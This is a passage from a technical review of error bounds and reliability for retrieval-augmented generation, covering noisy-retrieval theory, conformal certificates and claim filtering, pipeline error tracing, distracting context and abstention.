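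Weller and colleagues proved that an embedding with too few dimensions must miss some combinations of documents, but they can't say in advance which ones, and users may never ask for them. The theorem therefore doesn't imply a minimum rate of retrieval failure for any particular system. It also doesn't cover retrievers that are allowed an occasional mistake.

### Risk bounds for noisy retrieval

Even when the retriever finds useful documents, adding more of them can stop helping. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in a simplified model. The task is linear regression, which here means predicting a number y from a list x of d numbers, where y is a weighted sum of the entries in x plus random noise. The prompt contains m ordinary examples, each a pair of x and y, and n retrieved examples whose x lies close to the query.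 The "language model" is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear steps, trained only on ordinary examples. All data follow normal distributions, and error is the squared difference between prediction and truth.

Apart from noise that no method could remove, the expected error has two parts. Variance, the part due to random noise in the examples, falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of retrieved examples grows. Bias, the systematic part, does not. Up to constant factors, the bound on it is

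‖β‖² · [d/m + d² · (n/(m + n))²]

where β is the list of true weights in the regression. With 20 ordinary examples, the factor (n/(m + n))² is 0.04 for 5 retrieved examples, 0.25 for 20 and 0.81 for 180. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the error levels off above zero. The cause is a mismatch: the layer learned to use examples spread over the whole range of x, but retrieved examples cluster around the query. If the examples also become noisier and more distant further down the ranking, the error can grow without limit.

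*Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* (2024) also studies linear data, but reaches a more favourable result under different assumptions. It optimises the model for prompts with retrieved examples. If every example has a cosine similarity of at least α to the query, retrieval has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by α²d + 1. With α = 0.5 and d = 100, that is a factor of 26.

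Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, traced the growing error to how the model combines its examples. They compared two estimators on the same increasingly noisy data. The error of a simple attention layer that weights every example equally grew without limit, even when the retriever had chosen the right source. The error of ordinary least squares, a standard method that corrects for how the examples are distributed, shrank in proportion to 1/n. In simulations, giving reliable examples more weight also kept the attention layer stable. They mainly study training a model on retrieved data, and they leave open whether a trained attention layer would learn such weights by itself.

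These regression models are very different from a real RAG system. A language model has many nonlinear layers and answers in words instead of numbers, and most retrieved passages are not labelled examples. In the regression models, the noise in the examples averages to zero, so a large number of examples cancels it out. But if ten websites copy the same false claim, reading all ten does not cancel the error.

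Guo and colleagues tested the predictions with ATLAS and RAVEN, two language models built for use with retrieval. When they added retrieved question-and-answer pairs from the training data, accuracy first rose and then fell. When they added Wikipedia passages, up to 40 of them, accuracy rose slowly but steadily. They attribute the difference to the size of Wikipedia, where even lower-ranked passages often remain relevant. An operator therefore can't work out the best number of chunks from the theory and has to test different values on the actual corpus.

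### Why no bound covers every system

No error bound below 100 per cent can hold for all RAG systems. If the corpus contains only false answers, with one for every question, and the generator repeats the retrieved text, the system follows the RAG design but is always wrong.

A RAG system can be free of errors. For example, a help desk might accept only 300 fixed questions and use a frozen index and a model that always gives the same output for the same input. Staff can check all 300 answers by hand. If all are correct, the error rate is zero as long as the facts and components stay the same.

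Most systems accept open-ended questions, so nobody can check every answer in advance. A bound on their errors therefore has to rely on assumptions that connect the tested cases to future ones. *C-RAG*, for instance, uses a conformal method to calculate an upper confidence bound on the risk of a RAG system's outputs.

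## Statistical certificates and the assumptions they rest on

An operator can bound the error rate of a particular RAG system without knowing how its components affect each other, although no single bound covers every RAG system. The operator runs the whole pipeline on labelled questions, counts the failures and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate for future questions from the same source. The calculation uses only the final answers, so it counts a failure whether it began in the retriever, the prompt or the generator. This is the strongest argument that a RAG system can have a reliability guarantee. The mathematics is sound, but the limit holds only if future questions resemble the labelled ones, and some methods reach their target error rate mainly by withholding answers.

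### From calibration scores to a guarantee

Conformal methods start from a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples that played no part in building the system. The operator gives each example a score, such as the size of the system's error on it. Suppose there are 99 calibration scores, and a new question arrives whose score nobody knows yet. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 lowest, which means that it does not exceed the 95th-lowest calibration score. In general,

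P(new score ≤ k-th lowest of n calibration scores) ≥ 1 − α, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the error rate that the operator will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.

The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. A poor model produces high scores and therefore a high threshold, but the probability still holds. A 95 per cent guarantee does require at least 19 calibration examples, because with 18 the threshold would be the 19th-lowest score, which does not exist. The 95 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 99 examples, the probability for the particular set drawn could easily be 93 or 97 per cent.

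Exchangeability holds if all cases are independent draws from one distribution. It fails if, for example, a firm calibrates its assistant on questions about the old leave policy and employees then ask about the new one. The firm cannot detect this failure from the old examples alone.

### A bound on average risk

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound of this kind for a whole RAG system. It uses the average risk on the calibration set instead of ranks, and its inequalities require independent examples, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

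The method begins with a fixed protocol for generating outputs. The retriever finds N_rag worked examples, each an input with its reference output, and a template combines them with the new input. The language model then generates outputs until the protocol has accepted λ_g of them, rejecting any whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds λ_s. A configuration is a choice of N_rag, λ_g and λ_s. A risk function assigns each set of outputs a number between 0 and 1. The risk of a set with several outputs is that of the best one, so the bound on risk may be too optimistic for a user who reads only one of them.

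For a given configuration, the upper bound on risk is

α̂ = min { h⁻¹(ln(1/δ)/N ; R̂), Φ⁻¹(δ/e ; N, R̂) }

Here N is the number of calibration examples, R̂ is the average risk on them, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The function h(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how badly a true risk of b fits an observed risk of a. The h⁻¹ term is the value b above R̂ at which h(R̂, b) equals ln(1/δ)/N. The Φ⁻¹ term is the value of b at which the chance of at most N · R̂ wrong answers out of N, each wrong with probability b, is δ/e, where e ≈ 2.718.

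Suppose a firm tests its assistant on 1,000 questions, finds that 10 per cent of the answers are wrong, and wants an upper bound on the true error rate with 95 per cent confidence. For the first term, ln(1/0.05)/1,000 is about 0.0030, and h(0.10, b) reaches this value at b ≈ 0.125. For the second, δ/e is about 0.018, and a system with an error rate of 12.2 per cent would have about a 0.018 probability of making at most 100 errors in 1,000 answers. The bound is the smaller of the two values, about 12.2 per cent. With 100 questions and the same observed error rate, it would be about 18 per cent.

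The bound applies to average risk and not to each answer, although the paper's formula could suggest otherwise:

P[R(T(x), y) ≤ α̂] ≥ 1 − δ

T(x) stands for the outputs for input x, and y for the reference text. The proof limits the average risk over future cases, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that individual outputs can still have excessive risk. Read literally, however, the statement would mean that any single answer has a risk below 12.2 per cent with 95 per cent probability. A limit on the average does not guarantee this. An answer that is simply right or wrong has a risk of 0 or 1, so if 10 per cent of answers are wrong, the average risk is 10 per cent, but the risk of a single answer is below 12.2 per cent only 90 per cent of the time.

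A firm that compares several configurations on the same calibration set must also account for having chosen among them. *C-RAG* does this by dividing δ by the number of configurations, using the union bound. With 20 configurations, the bound in the example rises only modestly, from 12.2 to about 13.3 per cent. This correction protects against the selection effect that Li and Long analysed, but the firm must list the configurations in advance.

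Kang and colleagues tested the bound with Llama-2-7b on four text-generation tasks, including writing email subject lines. The bound stayed above the risk observed on test samples, often by only a small margin, and fell as the number of retrieved examples grew. They defined risk as 1 minus ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. An answer with one wrong date can share nearly all its words with the reference, so these certificates provide little evidence that an answer is true. An operator can use a different risk function, such as 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one, but must then label the calibration answers accordingly.

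### The proof that retrieval lowers risk

Kang and colleagues also proved that retrieval probably lowers the bound, but for a much simpler model than the one in their experiments. It has a single attention layer and treats each retrieved example as one token. The retriever must separate relevant examples from irrelevant ones better than chance, with limited variance. The layer must give every relevant example at least a certain amount of attention, d⁺, and its predictions without retrieval must be better than random. If the knowledge base is large enough,

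P(bound with retrieval < bound without) ≥ 1 − p_t − 25/(16 · N_rag)

where p_t depends on the quality of the layer and shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 15 retrieved examples, the last term is about 0.10, so the probability is at least 90 per cent minus p_t.

In this setting, a relevant example has the same correct output as the query, so the theorem doesn't cover documents that are on the right subject but false or out of date. It also requires N_rag to exceed 2/d⁺. Because the attention weights sum to 1, this is impossible when more than half of the retrieved examples are relevant, as they should be with a good retriever. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about real systems. The bound on average risk doesn't depend on the theorem, since calculating the bound requires no theory of how the model works.

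### A bound for limited shift

*C-RAG* has a further theorem for cases in which future questions come from a different distribution. It assumes that the shift is at most ρ in Hellinger distance, where

H(P, Q)² = 1 − Σ √(P(z) · Q(z))

and the sum runs over all possible cases z. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common. The theorem allows for the worst shift within that distance, using only the mean and variance of the risk on the calibration set.

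The bound that gives this protection is loose. If 2 per cent of future questions are of an entirely new kind and the others keep their old proportions, ρ is about 0.10. For the firm with 1,000 questions and 10 per cent observed risk, the theorem then gives a bound of about 37 per cent. Even at ρ = 0 it gives about 24 per cent, because the formula adds several allowances for sampling error. The total variation bound would add only 2 percentage points for this shift, if the operator knew the total variation distance.

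In the paper's tests, the bound remained informative up to ρ = 0.2, which corresponds to about 8 per cent entirely new questions. Kang and colleagues created these shifts by changing the weights of test examples, so they could calculate ρ, but an operator would have to assume a value, as with the total variation distance. Kang and colleagues note that up-to-date calibration examples are hard to collect in practice because users' questions change over time.

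### Deleting doubtful claims

A firm that wants more than a limit on average error can use conformal factuality, which removes claims from an answer until those that remain are probably all true. Mohri and Hashimoto developed the method for language models in 2024. Feng, Sui and colleagues adapted it to RAG in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (2025).

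A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims. A scoring function rates how well the retrieved documents support each claim, and a person or another model labels the claim as factual or not. Suppose an answer has three claims with scores of 0.82, 0.64 and 0.51, and the one at 0.64 is false. The system can remove the false claim only by removing every claim that scores 0.64 or lower, so the answer's calibration score is 0.64. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible calibration score. The operator sorts the calibration scores of all the answers and takes the k-th lowest as the threshold, using the formula for k given earlier.

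When a new question arrives, the system generates an answer, splits and scores it in the same way, and deletes every claim that does not score above the threshold. A language model then joins the remaining claims into readable text. If the cases are exchangeable and the calibration labels are right,

P(every retained claim is factual) ≥ 1 − α

A threshold of 0.64 would remove the false claim from the example answer, but also the true claim that scored 0.51. The method can only delete claims, so it can't correct a wrong date or add a missing condition.

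The target applies to whole answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a 95 per cent target does not mean that 95 per cent of the claims in each answer are factual. Up to 5 per cent of answers may contain a false claim, and some of those may contain several.

The quality of the scores determines how much of the answer survives. Feng and colleagues score a claim c against each retrieved document d and keep the highest result:

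score(c) = max over d of sim(question, d) · sim(c, d)

The function sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, with negative values set to zero. If a document has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.7 to the claim, it contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. This is quick to compute, but a document can be similar to a claim without supporting it. "Fujimori took office on 28 June" may score almost the same as the correct version, which says July. The guarantee still holds because such errors also occur in the calibration set and raise the threshold, but many true claims then fall below it.

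Chen and colleagues compared scoring functions and found that small models trained to judge whether a text implies a statement matched or beat much larger language models in their tests. Larger scorers were not reliably better, and in the Qwen family they were sometimes worse. An operator can therefore score claims with little compute. At high targets, however, every scoring function they tried removed many true claims.

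Labels matter even more, because the proof assumes they are correct. Feng and colleagues had a language model label the calibration claims, with the reference answers and retrieved documents in its prompt. Suppose the target is for 95 per cent of answers to contain no false claims, but 3 per cent of future answers retain a false claim that the labeller would have accepted. By the union bound, up to 8 per cent of answers could then contain a false claim. An operator can estimate this extra error by having people check a sample of the labels. The proof also covers only the retained claims, so the guarantee excludes any error the model introduces when it joins them into the rewritten text.

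### When the calibration set no longer fits

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration and test claims differ. They again assumed an oracle retriever, so retrieval caused none of the failures. A real system could also retrieve the wrong page, and its calibration set would have to contain such failures as often as they would occur in future use.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to generate and score the test answers, and calibrated on either claims from the same model or human-labelled claims written by GPT-4. When they calibrated on the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, particularly at high targets and most clearly in mathematics. Some scoring functions kept factuality above the target, but they removed many more true claims, and their advantage was not consistent when the researchers switched to Llama or SmolLM2. A firm that replaces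 its generator should therefore calibrate again, even if its documents and questions stay the same.

In another experiment, gpt-5-nano rewrote some of the true claims in the test answers as plausible false ones, at rates of 10, 25 or 50 per cent. As the rate rose, factuality dropped sharply below the target. The test was demanding because the researchers kept a false claim only if the model judged that it might have written the claim itself. The experiment shows how the filter responds to more convincing errors, but not how often they would occur in a deployed system.

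The remedy is to add similar false claims to the calibration set. When the test answers contained 25 per cent false claims, a calibration set with only 10 per cent left factuality far below the target. A high enough share in the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but many more answers became empty. Recalibration did not make the scoring function better at telling true claims from false ones. The convincing false claims still scored close to true ones, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excluded much of the correct material.

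### How empty answers count as supported

If the filter deletes every claim from an answer, the answer contains no false claims and satisfies the guarantee, so a system that never answered would reach 100 per cent factuality. For this reason, Chen and colleagues also report the non-empty rate (the same quantity as non-empty coverage), which is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured both sides of this trade-off for agentic retrieval. Their system searches first with the user's question and can make up to three searches, each retrieving up to ten passages. Filtering starts only after the model has written its answer. The searches for one question can depend on each other without breaking exchangeability, as long as the whole process stays the same for calibration and future questions.

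Agentic retrieval changes what the claim scores mean. For a passage from a follow-up search, the similarity score measures how well the passage matches the query the model wrote, not the user's question. If the model looks up the wrong person, a passage about that person can closely match both the query and a resulting claim, so the claim would get a high score even though it doesn't answer the question.

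The results for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on Natural Questions show how much the filter removes. "Fully supported" means the verifier found support for every retained claim. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the averages that Rehman and Yeh report.

| Target (%) | Non-empty answers (%) | Fully supported among non-empty answers (%) | Questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer (%) | Supported overall, counting empty answers (%) |
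|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| 80 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 61.9 | 82.6 |
| 85 | 63.0 | 82.2 | 51.8 | 88.8 |
| 90 | 51.4 | 84.5 | 43.4 | 92.1 |
| 92.5 | 35.8 | 86.2 | 30.8 | 95.0 |
| 95 | 17.2 | 89.1 | 15.4 | 98.1 |

The overall figure at the 95 per cent target comes from

P(supported) = P(empty) + P(non-empty) · P(supported | non-empty)

which gives 0.828 + 0.172 × 0.891 ≈ 0.981. Most of that 98 per cent consists of empty answers. Out of 100 questions, the unfiltered system gives about 65 fully supported answers and 35 with at least one unsupported claim. The filtered system gives about 15 fully supported answers, two with an unsupported claim, and 83 empty ones. A lawyer might accept this exchange, but a customer help desk would probably find it useless.

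The guarantee's 5 per cent limit on answers with unsupported claims applies to all answers, including empty ones, which contain no claims. If only 17.2 per cent of answers are non-empty, up to 0.05/0.172, or 29 per cent, of the answers users see could contain an unsupported claim without violating the guarantee. The observed share was about 11 per cent, below this limit but above the 5 per cent that a user might expect.

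The models lost fewer answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. At the 95 per cent target, GPT-6 Luna kept 51.2 per cent of answers non-empty, and 95.6 per cent of those were fully supported. Llama 3.1 8B kept 60.2 per cent, with 94.6 per cent of those fully supported. On Natural Questions, Llama kept 21.0 per cent, so the steep loss there was not limited to one model.

These percentages come from little data. Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions per dataset, selected because Wikipedia contained usable evidence for them. They split the same 60 answers 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Repeating the split shows how much the result depends on the division, but it adds no new questions or answers. At the 95 per cent target, the test halves for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions contained an average of only about five non-empty answers. Each model also checked the support for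 its own claims, so a misreading that affected both the answer and the check could go unnoticed.

The small calibration sets may have increased the loss of answers. With 30 examples and a 95 per cent target, k is 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration set. A single convincing error can therefore empty many answers. At the 92.5 per cent target, k is 29. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, lowering k by one raised GPT-6 Luna's non-empty coverage from 36.5 to 67.3 per cent. With several hundred calibration questions, the 95 per cent threshold would depend less on one extreme case, though the scoring function would still fail to separate some true claims from false ones.

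### Guarantees for groups and for shares of claims

Some later methods aim to make the guarantee more useful to individual users. A single threshold gives the promised probability only on average, so an assistant can meet its target and still often fail on questions about parental leave. Ye, Pan and Li point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that such a threshold can protect too little on hard questions and too much on easy ones.

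Feng and colleagues address this with a separate guarantee for each group of questions, such as a topic or a level of difficulty. They fit the threshold as a function of the group, and at a 95 per cent target they penalise a threshold that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Their method also uses the retrieved documents, which let it keep up to 60 per cent more claims than conformal methods that ignore them, at the same target, in tests on Wikipedia and medical questions. If parental leave is one of the groups, an employee who asks about it gets a guarantee for that topic, but the guarantee is still an average within the group. The operator must also define the groups in advance and have enough labelled examples for each. Ye and colleagues instead learn a threshold that varies continuously with features of the prompt.

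An operator can also keep more of the answer by limiting the share of unsupported claims instead of the chance that an answer contains any. *CiteGuard* converts each claim's score into a p-value, a measure of how surprising the score would be if the claim were unsupported. It then applies standard procedures to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of unsupported claims among those it accepts. On Natural Questions and on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, it cut this rate from 28–31 per cent to below 10 per cent and kept 86–92 per cent of the supported claims.

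That is a far better balance than in Rehman and Yeh's experiments, but the guarantee is weaker. If every answer contained ten claims and one was unsupported, the false-discovery rate would be 10 per cent, but no answer would be fully supported. This may be acceptable for a long research summary whose reader checks the important points. It is less suitable for instructions in which one wrong step spoils the result. The method also relies on exchangeability, so a change in the generator or the documents can invalidate the guarantee.

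### Guarantees for the evidence

Other methods apply the conformal calculation to the retrieved documents. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) filters passages before generation to keep a chosen share of the relevant ones, such as 90 per cent. In its tests, the actual share was close to the target. This limits how much relevant evidence the filter removes, but not how often the generator misreads the passages that remain.

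*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to select chunks that probably come from the correct source. This selection improved answer quality by up to 6 per cent on some datasets. Geissler and colleagues caution that the statistical guarantee does not hold in general, because it requires the samples to be exchangeable, and whether they are depends on how the operator set up the retriever.

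*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) presents a method that looks for evidence against a claim as well as for it. One of its examples is the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. A filter that searches only for support would show the user the lower figure and hide the conflict. The method returns both passages, the first in a support set and the second in a refutation set.

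For the supporting set, the calibration score is 1 minus the highest probability of support that the scoring model gives to a valid passage. The contradicting set uses the probability of contradiction instead. The system returns every passage that passes the resulting threshold for each set. If a valid passage is among the retrieved documents, the probability that the set includes at least one is at least 1 − α. When valid evidence exists on both sides, the union bound gives a probability of at least 1 − 2α that both sets include a valid passage.

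The method met its 90 per cent target on VitaminC, a dataset built from such pairs of Wikipedia revisions. With 2,000 claims each for calibration and testing, the support set included valid evidence for 92.1 per cent of the claims that had some, and the refutation set for 92.9 per cent. However, support sets contained 3.3 passages on average, and fewer than half of the passages in them were valid support.

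Results on FEVER were weaker, even though Jenkins and Cardei recalibrated the method on FEVER claims. With a 90 per cent target, coverage was 83.3 per cent for support and 81.5 per cent for refutation. Shuffling the data before splitting it reduced the shortfall for support, which suggests that claims from different Wikipedia pages varied in difficulty and that the original order had separated them. Exchangeability can therefore fail within a single dataset. Setting separate thresholds for groups of pages raised support coverage to 86.9 per cent, but the researchers chose this change after seeing the shortfall.

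Jenkins and Cardei also ran a small trial of the whole pipeline, with 60 questions and a corpus of 15,000 passages. The generator's answers yielded 194 claims, many of them remarks about missing information. The retriever had found no supporting passage for 176 of these claims, so the guarantee for the support set did not apply to them. The set included the available support for 17 of the other 18. But the system marked more than half of the claims without support as supported, and it did not abstain on any of the 142 claims for which the retrieved passages held no evidence either way. The guarantee covers only whether the set includes evidence that the retriever has found, while the verdict on each claim depends on a scoring model that no certificate covers.

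## Experiments that trace wrong answers to a stage of the pipeline

An operator can bound how often a system gives wrong answers without knowing what to repair. To find the faulty stage, researchers record what each stage passes to the next and look for where the correct answer was lost. None of the experiments below add false documents to the corpus, so most of the errors come from how the systems handled accurate documents.

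### Where a small pipeline loses answers

Muthyam's *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* follows 500 questions through one pipeline in 56 runs with different settings. The questions come from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. The corpus held 20,958 such paragraphs. Because the paragraph belonging to each question was known, Muthyam could check after every stage whether the answer was still there.

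Some answers were lost before the search began, so no improvement to the retriever or the generator could recover them. The program cut the paragraphs into chunks of equal length and discarded very short leftovers. With chunks of 80 tokens, 23 of the 500 questions became unanswerable because the answer was in a discarded leftover or had been split by a cut. With chunks of 140 tokens, only three did.

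The next table shows results, averaged over four chunk sizes, as the retriever returned more chunks. "Exact match" is the share of answers identical to the reference, apart from details such as capital letters. The last column follows from the two before it. If the answer was in the prompt for 79.6 per cent of questions and only 36.7 per cent of answers were correct, the generator must have failed on at least 42.9 per cent of questions even though the prompt contained the answer.

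| Chunks retrieved | Right paragraph found (%) | Answer in the prompt (%) | Exact match (%) | Wrong with the answer in the prompt (%, at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 45.5 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 74.9 | 48.1 | 26.8 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 40.8 | 37.0 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 79.6 | 36.7 | 42.9 |

Retrieval improved with every added chunk, but answer accuracy peaked at three chunks and then fell. A team that tuned only the retriever would have chosen five chunks and built the least accurate system in the table.

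Muthyam suggests that the longer prompts may have overloaded the generator or that the software cut them short. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small model from 2022, and the software truncated its input at 512 tokens. With five chunks, the average input was already 470 tokens. Software usually shortens an overlong prompt by removing the end, and in this prompt the question came after the chunks, so the model may sometimes have received the chunks without the question. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

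Two of the other runs support this explanation. In one, the system used five 80-token chunks, which fit easily within the limit, and the program replaced each retrieved chunk with a random one 20 per cent of the time. The system still answered 39.4 per cent of questions correctly. In the other, it used five 120-token chunks with no random replacements and answered only 19.6 per cent correctly, although the answer was in the prompt more often (81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 63.0). If irrelevant text were the main problem, the run with random chunks should have done worse.

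Truncation doesn't fully explain the results either. With 140-token chunks, accuracy was 26.0 per cent for four chunks but 45.4 per cent for five. Longer prompts should have lowered accuracy, so the way the program packed the chunks may also have affected it. The study has one author and tested one small generator on one dataset. It shows that better retrieval can accompany worse answers, but the cause in this pipeline remains uncertain.

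### More documents with stronger models

Stronger generators can benefit from extra chunks, so the fall in Muthyam's experiment is not a general rule. In *RAGChecker*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested eight systems that combined two retrievers with four generators, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, on 4,162 questions from ten fields. In a further test, they increased the number of chunks from 5 to 20. The chunks then contained 77.6 per cent of the claims in the reference answers, up from 61.5 per cent, but the overall score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the answers, rose only from 51.7 to 53.4.

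RAGChecker finds such losses by comparing individual claims. A language model splits the reference answer and the system's answer into claims and checks which of the retrieved chunks support each one. If a claim from the reference is in none of the chunks, the retriever missed it. If it is in a chunk but not in the answer, the generator failed to use it. With the better retriever, the chunks covered 83.5 per cent of the reference claims. GPT-4 used only 60.4 per cent of those, so generation lost more information than retrieval did.

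The method also sorts wrong claims by origin. In the same system, 28.9 per cent of all claims in the answers were wrong but supported by a chunk that also contained relevant information. A further 3.5 per cent were wrong and supported only by an irrelevant chunk, and 5.7 per cent were wrong and not supported by any chunk. Most of the wrong claims were therefore supported by the retrieved text. The generators tended to draw on all of a relevant chunk, including the parts that did not answer the question.

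A claim counts as wrong here if the reference answer doesn't support it. This includes true statements that the reference leaves out, so the 38 per cent total is probably too high. To check RAGChecker's scores, Ru and colleagues had people compare 280 pairs of answers. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human judgements, compared with 0.70 between two human judges.

In another experiment, a prompt told the generator to use more of the relevant information and ignore the rest. The share of relevant claims it used rose from 59.2 to 63.7 per cent, but the share of wrong claims taken from the chunks also rose, from 35.4 to 38.1 per cent. Making a model rely more on its documents can therefore make it copy more of their irrelevant content.

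Models far larger than FLAN-T5 also make more errors on very long prompts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 405B lost 26.5 percentage points of accuracy on the longer documents and fell behind several much smaller models. When asked about things that did not appear in the documents, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer 41.7 per cent of the time with the shorter documents and 53.9 per cent with the longer ones. GLM 4.5 Air did so 3.4 and 12.4 per cent of the time. The difference between these two models was much larger than the effect of document length.

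Searching repeatedly helps somewhat. *SagaScale* (2026) tests models on questions about full-length novels. Accuracy fell as the books got longer, whether the system searched once, searched repeatedly (agentic retrieval) or put as much of the book as possible into the prompt, but it fell least with agentic retrieval.

### How irrelevant text changes an answer

Giving a model documents that don't contain the answer can be worse than giving it none. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares its model's scores on factual questions with and without related documents that lacked the answer. The documents reduced the score by 30 to 40 per cent relative to the score without them, so a model that answered half the questions correctly from memory would drop to between 30 and 35 per cent. Training the model on questions with irrelevant documents shrank the reduction to 10 per cent, which shows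 that the weakness depends partly on training.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. In one example, the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Computers are useful" before it lowers the model's score for "Berlin", although the added sentence suggests no other capital.

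They traced part of this effect to a small number of attention heads, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads shifted some of their attention to it and pushed the output towards words related to it. They also passed on less information from the question, which accounted for most of the drop in their support for the right answer. Blocking about ten heads, or 1 per cent of the total, from reading the added text restored an average of 57 per cent of the lost accuracy across four tasks. With these heads blocked, the models still kept most of the benefit of useful documents.

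Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, found a similar pattern in a RAG setting. They mainly studied Llama 3 8B on questions that require facts from several passages. For each answer, they built an attribution graph, a map of how strongly each token influenced others as the model computed its output. They compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers on each of three datasets. When the answer was wrong, information had passed through fewer intermediate steps and come from fewer places than when it was correct, and it depended heavily on a few tokens.

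This comparison alone can't show what caused the errors, because hard questions could produce both wrong answers and simpler graphs, and the retriever may have missed the evidence in some cases. The researchers also used 667 questions whose prompts contained both supporting and irrelevant passages. When the model answered incorrectly, its early layers connected the question's words to each other less, and the question was linked more directly to answer text copied from the passages. The model seemed to pick out text that resembled the question before it had worked out what the question required. Asked where a film's director was born, for instance, such a model might give the birthplace of an actor in the film.

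They then changed the model's attention while it was answering. In the early layers, they strengthened the connections within the question by half and halved the attention to the passages. In the later layers, they strengthened the connections between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. This is better evidence of a cause than the graphs, because only the attention changed. However, the researchers designed the change after studying the same questions, so the gain on new ones may be smaller. Both studies required access to the models' internal computations and covered only fairly small open models, so their results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

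### Answering without enough evidence

When the evidence is missing, the generator can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Sufficient Context* by separating questions whose prompts contained enough information from those whose prompts did not. They call a context sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes it sufficient. The definition doesn't require the text to be true, so it can be applied without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of sufficiency matched human labels in 93 per cent of 115 test cases.

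The strongest models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the context was sufficient. When they still failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so better retrieval alone would not remove all errors. With insufficient context, wrong answers and abstentions both became more common.

Adding documents also made the models abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without documents (%) | Abstained with documents (%) |
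|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 18.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |

Some of this decrease is desirable, since Gemini could not have answered anything correctly while it declined every question. But wrong answers replaced some of the abstentions. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may make a model more confident, even if the text isn't enough to answer the question. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

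Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the models answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly. Sometimes the answer was already in their parametric knowledge, or they could combine that knowledge with an incomplete document. Other correct answers were probably guesses, which are right half the time on yes-or-no questions.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) used a prompt that told the model to answer only from the documents. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no documents and a different instruction, it answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly, about six points more than with normal retrieval. With normal retrieval, it lost eight correct answers because the retriever missed the evidence. One was the name of the American football team that Colin Kaepernick played for. The results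 with and without documents aren't strictly comparable because the instruction changed, but the abstentions show that a prompt can suppress knowledge the model has.

Whether a system should answer or abstain depends on what it is for. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) distinguish four cases, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether the documents contain it. They train the model to answer if either source is good enough and to abstain if neither is. In the last case they discourage even a correct answer, because it would be a lucky guess. A general assistant might follow this scheme, but a law firm that needs a source for every statement might want the system to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer.

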